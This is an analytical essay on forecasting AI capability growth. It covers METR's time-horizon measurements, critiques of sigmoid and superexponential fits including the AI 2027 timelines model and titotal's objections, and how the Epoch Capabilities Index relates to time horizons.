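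Errors that grow with task length matter more because they change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. In the note, the original paper's author reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that wrong estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The author thinks the long-run doubling time is reliable because the tasks cover a 10,000-fold range of lengths.

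*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that equal ratios of human time are not equal steps for an AI, which even perfect timings would not show.

### Naam's comparison with company data

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most work. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole of their work than when automatic checks did. METR has also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

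In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. METR had not tested all the models, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that at 80% success these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model, and 41 times Google's. He estimated 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure was therefore about 12 minutes.

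One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may not be the right measure, and METR's results give this some support. Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, but in November Kinniment and colleagues found a 50% horizon of about the same length. For Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was about a seventh of its 50% horizon. Applying that ratio to 27 hours gives a little under four hours, which is nearly 20 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times. This correction is rough because METR's newer tasks are harder, but it still leaves a large gap.

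Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam had almost no Anthropic data to compare, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The objection about impossible tasks could explain more of the gap. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but in a real company some requests are too vague or need access that the model doesn't have. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% overall, a model must then complete 94% of the rest. With the β of 0.6 used earlier, that makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter, even though the model is equally capable. If 20% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero. The shorter horizon may describe the model's usefulness to a company quite well, because the company has to deal with those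 failures, but it is a poor measure of how well the model does tasks that are possible.

A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay a milestone by five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent rate. But Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. That would undermine the doubling time, the part of METR's work that has held up best. Four months of data from one company is a very short record, though, and the slower growth could also reflect a change in the work staff give to AI, since people tend to give better models harder tasks.

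## The claim that AI progress passed its inflection point in 2025

Naam doubts that METR's time horizons describe ordinary company work. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania accept the horizons but dispute the exponential curve that METR fits to them. In February 2026, they fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that growth was fastest at an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Newer models have since had time horizons far above that curve. Ge and colleagues' explanation of why growth might stop has held up better than their date for the inflection point.

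### One sigmoid through fifteen models

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve, which they call a sigmoid:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two constants set the steepness of the curve and the date of its inflection point. They chose all three constants to minimise the mean squared error between the curve and the measured horizons. METR had also tried a sigmoid in an appendix to its 2025 paper, and put the inflection point far in the future.

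The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The units must be square minutes, because 27 square hours would mean a typical error of about five hours, longer than any horizon in the data. The typical error is therefore about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

Ge and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison. Both errors are in-sample, so they measure how well each curve fits the points it was fitted to, and the sigmoid has an extra constant to adjust. The sigmoid was also fitted to minimise squared error in the horizons themselves, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimise squared error in their logarithms.

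### How the loss function moves the date

A rough reconstruction shows how much the loss matters. The longest horizon was about an hour in late February 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes on 7 August, when GPT-5 came out. A logistic curve through both points, with its inflection point on 6 June, has a ceiling of about 3.6 hours and an early doubling time of two and a half months. Extended backwards, the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of seven seconds in March 2023 and GPT-2 a horizon of a few millionths of a second in 2019.

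Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes, so the reconstructed curve is wrong by a factor of 35 for that model. That miss adds only 15 square minutes to the total error, while a 10% miss on GPT-5 would add 188. Squared error in minutes therefore gives the newest models nearly all the weight, and the curve can fit the early ones very badly with little effect on the total. With logarithms, the miss on GPT-4 would add about 1,400 times as much error as the miss on GPT-5.

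A sigmoid fitted to logarithms must also fit the early models, so its early doubling time must be much longer. The recent models sit above that slower trend because doubling times became shorter after 2023. A logistic curve can't match this upward bend because it bends downward everywhere on a logarithmic axis. The closest fit has a ceiling so high that the curve looks like an exponential, which is presumably why METR's own attempt put the inflection point so late.

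Logarithms suit these data better, because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR thinks the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two, so GPT-5's could be from about 70 minutes to four and a half hours. The sigmoid typically misses by only five minutes, far less than that uncertainty, so much of its close fit comes from fitting noise.

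Still, the data showed some sign of a slowdown. From September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, to November 2025, the points lie close to a straight line on a linear axis. When growth adds the same number of minutes each month, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Human time may also be a misleading scale over part of this period. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ surprisingly little in how hard they are for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easy stretch before 2025 and have been on the harder one since. If we measured progress by the difficulty of the tasks instead of their length, the later gains would look larger compared with the earlier ones, which is the opposite of a slowdown. (They don't challenge the exponential trend itself.)

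### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

The second model in the paper tries to explain the growth. It separates what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, b, from what it gains by training to reason through a problem before answering, r:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Both b and r are sigmoid functions of the release date, and r is zero for models without reasoning. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. In their account, base ability grew exponentially as developers added data and computing power, until this became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall growth going.

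This time they fitted the curves to the models' results on individual tasks. The curve for base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out. The curve for reasoning has its inflection point on 6 June 2026, more than six months after the last model in the data. The second date is less reliable because logistic fits tend to put the inflection point too early when the data end before it.

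They also tried the same formula with exponentials and with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces.

| Curve | What the fit uses | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Sigmoids for base and reasoning | Task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
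| Splines for base and reasoning | Task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Exponentials for base and reasoning | Task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues think the second row makes sigmoids more plausible than exponentials within their model. But the last row is a reason for caution about these errors. Its formula becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is zero, so METR's curve is a special case of it. A general formula never fits worse than its special case when both minimise the same error, yet the error in the last row is eight times that of METR's curve. The ranking depends heavily on how they fitted each curve as well as on its shape.

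They also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model, in which capability is the product of several equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, capability grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, growth slows steadily as one component after another levels off. After the last, capability is at least a quarter of its ceiling, and it soon stops growing unless a new component is added.

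Suppose there are three components, each of which would double every 12 months by itself. Together they double every four months at first. The doubling time rises to six months once one component levels off, and to 12 months once two have. Growth stops when the third levels off.

The plateau follows from giving every component a ceiling, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't establish whether real components have ceilings or how high they are. The simplified version also can't match METR's horizons, whose growth sped up in percentage terms. Each sigmoid bends downward on a logarithmic axis, and multiplying quantities adds their logarithms, so the product of sigmoids bends downward too and its percentage growth can never speed up. The model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, which the theorem doesn't cover, can speed up because the "1 +" in its formula means reasoning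 has no effect until it arrives and then raises the growth rate for a while.

### The models that came next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it never fully doubles after that. On the reconstructed curve, the time horizon was about 1.8 hours at the inflection point on 6 June 2025 and should never have reached 3.6 hours. The table compares this curve with METR's old trend, which starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months.

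| Model | Reconstructed sigmoid | Seven-month exponential | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours on the original tasks, 5.3 on version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 2.9 hours | About 12 hours on version 1.1 |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 3.5 hours | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours on a harder set |

Opus 4.5 is the cleanest test, because METR measured it on the same tasks that Ge and colleagues used. It came out later in the same month as the last model in their sample. METR added its time horizon to the public chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. The estimate of 4.8 hours is above the curve's ceiling, but it is uncertain by a factor of two, so it doesn't rule out the curve.

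Opus 4.6 comes much closer to doing so. Cotra quotes a 95% interval for it that starts at 5.3 hours, well above the ceiling. The change of task set can't explain this, since it raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%. Nobody has a similar conversion for the tasks behind the 27-hour figure, but those tasks would have to inflate horizons more than sevenfold for the corrected figure to fall below the ceiling.

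METR (2026), a January note by one of the original METR paper's main authors, reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since that paper. The reconstructed sigmoid allows only 3.6-fold growth in total from the one-hour horizon of early 2025. The note also warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements, which is another reason to distrust an inflection point dated to the day.

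The seven-month exponential was also too low. It was slightly further from the measurements than the sigmoid until February 2026, and closer after that. The closest exponentials were fitted to models from 2023 or 2024 onward and had doubling times of three to four months.

The two-part model is no more accurate than METR's old trend. Ge and colleagues calculated that its forecasts would stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flatten, so Opus 4.6 was already far above the model's forecast in February. In November, five months after the supposed inflection point in reasoning, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

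Scott Alexander had attacked the forecast at Astral Codex Ten in May. He ranked it first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of failed forecasts of solar power and birth rates, and showed how the next model had departed from the curve. He says the team thought a plateau was likely, but in the preprint Ge and colleagues only called it a plausible alternative, and said that continued exponential growth was plausible too.

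The criticism fits the later version better. For the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, the title changed from a question to a denial, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract repeats the claims that the inflection point has already passed and that the paper aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. It also adds a call for better methods of evaluating AI forecasts.

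METR's explanation of its method doesn't mention the paper, but its objection to estimating a ceiling before any slowdown is visible applies here.

### Growth that depends on further breakthroughs

If AI capability is a product of components that each level off, steady exponential growth requires breakthroughs that add new components. Ge and colleagues suggest reading METR's forecast as a prediction that such breakthroughs will continue. They think this extrapolation is sensible because breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but there is no guarantee of another on the scale of reasoning. Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves has the same structure.

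Other evidence supports the idea that reasoning separately sped up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, mentions a visible break in METR's trend around the time of o1. Both findings concern when growth sped up and don't show how much more progress reasoning can bring.

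Looking at how developers train reasoning models may be more useful for predicting whether the faster growth will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning, took up a sizable share of developers' computing power. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase that amount tenfold without more computing power overall, but one that already uses 50% can only double it. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November estimate shows no sign of the slowdown yet, although the new tasks make the comparison rough.

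The continued growth could mean that reasoning has a much higher ceiling than Ge and colleagues estimated, or that a new component has arrived. Their general argument is compatible with both, since anyone can add another sigmoid after the fact to explain the growth. Testing it would require specifying in advance what counts as a new component and how much more growth the existing ones allow.

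## AI 2027 and the superexponential curve

Ten months before Ge and colleagues fitted METR's data with a curve that slows down, two forecasters had given a probability of nearly one half to a curve that speeds up until it becomes infinite. Their work accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario in which a leading company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. The forecasting model had serious faults, and correcting them pushed its dates back by more than two years. In November 2026, its authors forecast 2027 again, on different grounds.

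### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when the first superhuman coder will be developed. By its definition, a company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The milestone covers building and running experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

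AI 2027's simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts in March 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. This doubling time was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months it had found since 2024.

Each forecaster then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, or about 250 hours of work. Lifland thought six months would be about right for real tasks timed with the best engineers. He raised the figure to 10 years, or 20,000 hours, because METR's tasks and testers set a lower bar. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

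Lifland and Jurkovic were also unsure about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

A simulation ran thousands of times with different values for the doubling time, the required horizon and the shape of the curve. It typically added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the public ones METR had tested. It also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. With Lifland's estimates, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

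### Why the curve becomes infinite after 45 months

Lifland and Jurkovic described the 10% rule in words. In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

If the first doubling takes T₀, the second takes 0.9T₀, the third 0.81T₀, and so on. The time for n doublings is a geometric series:

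t = T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T₀(1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 10T₀. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, which end in December 2028. Solving for n and putting it into H = H₀·2^n gives the time horizon at month t:

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.58

The exponent is ln 2 / ln(1/0.9). The table compares this curve with an exponential that starts at the same 15 minutes with the same doubling time. It leaves out any effect of AI on research.

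| Months after March 2025 | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 42 | 160 hours | 14 million hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

This is mildly hyperbolic growth. The horizon's percentage growth rate is proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.15. The corresponding exponent is about 0.55 in Roodman's model of world output and about 1 in the 1960 population equation.

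The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold makes little difference to the date on the superexponential curve. Lifland's threshold of 10 years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months, or 6.3 doublings longer. Those doublings take 28 months on the exponential curve, from December 2028 to April 2031, but less than eight months on the superexponential, from August 2027 to April 2028.

The starting horizon hardly matters either. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. Under the formula, a model starting at 15 nanoseconds reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 44.6 months instead of 29, whereas the same model would need 17 years on the exponential.

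### titotal's objections

The time until the singularity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months if doubling times shrink by 5%, 45 months if they shrink by 10%, and 30 months if they shrink by 15%. The original model used 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. A 10% reduction fits that estimate, because each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. But titotal doubts the premise for language models, because there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones.

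Another objection concerns the assumption that AI speeds up research. The simulation applied this assumption to every run, so even its "exponential" runs were superexponential, and its superexponential runs accelerated for two reasons. When titotal ran the same rule backwards to 2022, AI research moved at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI. This implies that AI tools slowed research down in 2022, which nobody thinks happened.

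The critique's most damaging comparison is between two curves with three adjustable parameters each. The first is a superexponential fitted to METR's data, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The second, which titotal calls "quadexp", also speeds up but never becomes infinite. The curves are almost impossible to tell apart on a chart of the data, but by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and quadexp gives one of a few months. METR had only 11 data points at the time, while the full simulation had about nine adjustable parameters.

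To show how much freedom this leaves, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data, and endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Superexponential from *AI 2027*, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
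| "Quadexp" | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The predictions in the top two rows have already failed, because the best public models were still far short of 1.5 months in November 2026. The second row uses Jurkovic's central estimates, so its failure counts against the version of the model that gave the earliest dates.

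### The assumed ceiling on RE-Bench

Lifland put more weight on a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR on which a model can keep improving its score. The typical human expert scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI model in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the average they expected from the best human. They then added time for everything RE-Bench leaves out, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. This gave Lifland a median of December 2028.

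AI 2027 fitted a logistic curve to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5. Early data rarely show where such a curve will level off, so it assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, although METR's estimates for the individual problems averaged 1.67. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the current score, which meant that AI would never reach 1.5. Logistic fits tend to put the ceiling too low, and this one is no better as a forecast, but it shows that the 2026 date came from the assumed ceiling.

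Lifland and Jurkovic tried only ceilings well above 1.5. They reported that the ceiling made little difference, since moving it by 0.25 shifted the forecast date by only about half a year. With a ceiling of 1.4, the forecast event would never happen.

The fitted curve had little effect because the simulation used a range of dates entered by each forecaster instead. Jurkovic's 80% range ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in January 2031. The forecasters defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, which is reasonable when the curve itself depends on a guess. They largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and left it out of their next model.

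### The corrections and the defence

Lifland and his co-authors published a long reply in late 2025. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and traced the strange result for 2022 to a bug. Their research speed multiplier is 1 when AI contributes nothing. Lifland had meant the excess over 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 in early 2025 to 7.5 with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the excess would be the geometric mean of those two numbers, 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of the full multipliers, 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median by nine months.

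Comments by another critic, Peter Johnson, led to other corrections. The largest, which Lifland had made in May 2025, gave more weight to diminishing returns in research and added 13 months. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters also corrected a chart that they had used to publicise the scenario. Its curve didn't come from their forecasting model. The caption described doublings of the horizon that got 15% easier each time, but a bug applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm, so the curve rose too fast in 2025. The forecasters had cited new AI models that landed near the curve as weak evidence for their forecast. They replied that their actual model predicted slower growth that year, so the same results would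 have looked even better against it.

They kept the superexponential curve and thought they should have given it more than a 45% chance. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at every coding task, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible after a finite amount of progress, the horizon has to reach infinity in finite time, which an exponential curve cannot do. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman AI only needs a horizon longer than any task one person could complete in a lifetime, which an exponential curve can reach.

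AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* also observes that a good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a poor one can write neither. Long projects rely on a few general abilities, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI with enough of these abilities for one-year projects might need little more for two-year projects.

Even if both arguments are right, they don't establish when growth starts to speed up or by how much. The forecasters' intuitions didn't quite match their formula. Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings before checking what his answers would imply, and found that the 10% rule sped up too much at short horizons. He expected the main acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months. The team looked for a better formula that was about as simple, found none, and kept the old one, with each doubling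 8% shorter than the last in the median case.

Their better answer to the nanosecond example was that if shorter doublings come from greater ability, an AI with a much lower starting horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. This shifts the whole curve to a later date. It is a sensible way to use the formula, but it means the starting doubling time and the 10% were judgements about AI at a 15-minute horizon and cannot be carried over to any other starting point.

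Measurements since then don't settle whether growth is exponential or superexponential. By November 2026, 20 months after the start, the plain exponential gives an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours and the superexponential gives 12 hours. METR's November result, roughly converted to 80% success, is below both, at a little under four hours. But the next doubling should take 4.5 months on the exponential and 2.5 months on the superexponential, and METR's estimate of 3.6 months is in between. Both comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks. For a narrower set of tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that progress in 50% time horizons is already well into its superexponential phase.

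### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

In December 2025, the team replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the automation of coding and then of research. The new model also replaces the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

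| Published | Milestone | Whose forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland, time-horizon model | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland, overall judgement | 2030 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland, revised time-horizon model | February 2029 |
| Late 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's estimates, all corrections | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
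| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the forecasters | During 2027 |

The forecasts moved more in 2026 than the table shows, because the milestones differ. Kokotajlo's August date for SAR was only about half a year later than his April date for the Automated Coder, a much easier milestone.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR's new measurements. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months, or somewhat less if each doubling takes less time than the last.

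By August, the team no longer favoured time horizons for predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1.

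Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift's excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A threshold of 40 would delay the date by only about five months. The current uplift is the weak point because it comes largely from surveys and personal judgement. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly its lower bound. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives spring 2029.

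### Grading the scenario's pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the forecasters' own review of the scenario, found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, while scores on one coding benchmark had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

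The time-horizon grade depended on which of their curves they used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty chart. Even the higher grade is weak evidence of superexponential growth, because after a year the 10% rule and the plain exponential differ by only about a fifth, far less than METR's measurement error.

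In July, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75%. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This method assumes that events will keep following the scenario at a steady fraction of its speed. Because the scenario already assumes that progress will accelerate, the method cannot test whether it will.

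### Several routes to 2027

In November 2026, after METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Several simple extrapolations supported these forecasts.

| What they extrapolated | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing experiments), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
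| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |

The first row gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The fourth gives December if staff reports are accurate, and July if all the speed-up came in the past 12 months. None of the rows uses the 10% rule or a time-horizon threshold, so the 2027 date no longer depends on the curve that titotal criticized.

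The agreement is still weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because several of the rows use data from Anthropic and some rely on the same staff reports. The speed-ups in those reports may be far too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question about trade-offs imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

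The team's earliest date, February 2027, is the median for SAR in selected runs of the AI Futures Model. They kept only the runs in which AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, a figure they inferred from METR's report. But in August, the chance of a speed-up that large was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The date therefore comes from the extreme runs of a model that had just produced a large error, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about what caused the error. The dates moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

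Other forecasters accept much of the evidence but expect a later date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration produce large differences in dates. Naam compares the original scenario with company data and finds that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

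The step from SAR to TED-AI is a separate dispute. Tadepalli argues that faster AI research at one company is no evidence that AI will master other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect. A variant of the team's model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much this could matter by separating skill at getting good experimental results from skill at judging whether those results will be useful in the real world. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the rate that Lifland and colleagues assume for research taste, but in February 2029 if real-world judgement improves at a sixth of that rate because it is harder to measure and train.

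## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the choice of vertical scale

One of the November 2026 forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher extrapolated how much faster research gets per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. This assumes that a point is worth about the same at every level of the index. The best ECI scores have risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. The two charts cover much the same models and differ mainly in how they space the vertical axis, and test results alone can't determine which spacing is right.

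### How many benchmarks become one score

Models usually outgrow a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so hardly any test is useful for both GPT-4 and the models of late 2026. The ECI joins tests together through models that took more than one of them. It uses item response theory, the same exam-scoring method as the reanalysis of METR's data. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

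p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the actual scores. It does not use release dates, companies or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since scores near the extremes reveal little about its capability.

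The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

The table compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles. The last row assumes that models gain 14 points a year.

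| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |
| Time needed | 2.5 years | 11 months |

The 14 points a year come from Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models since September 2024, fitted to models released up to June 2026. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. The line gives 168 for 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for a new leading model. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which the line doesn't reach until April 2027. That score was a record, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later.

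Fable 5.2 may be less than five months ahead of the trend, because scores can shift when Epoch AI adds new results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but the November newsletter gives it 169. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar three-point shift, its lead is about two and a half months.

### Why one trend is straight and the other exponential

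The ECI and METR's time horizon rest on almost the same equation. This is easiest to see from the logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p):

ECI: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D)

METR: ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

The ECI is in effect a logarithmic scale. Its score C takes the place of ln h, the logarithm of the time horizon, and benchmark difficulty takes the place of the logarithm of task length. If the ECI and the time horizon track the same ability, a linear rise in C implies a linear rise in ln h, and therefore exponential growth in h.

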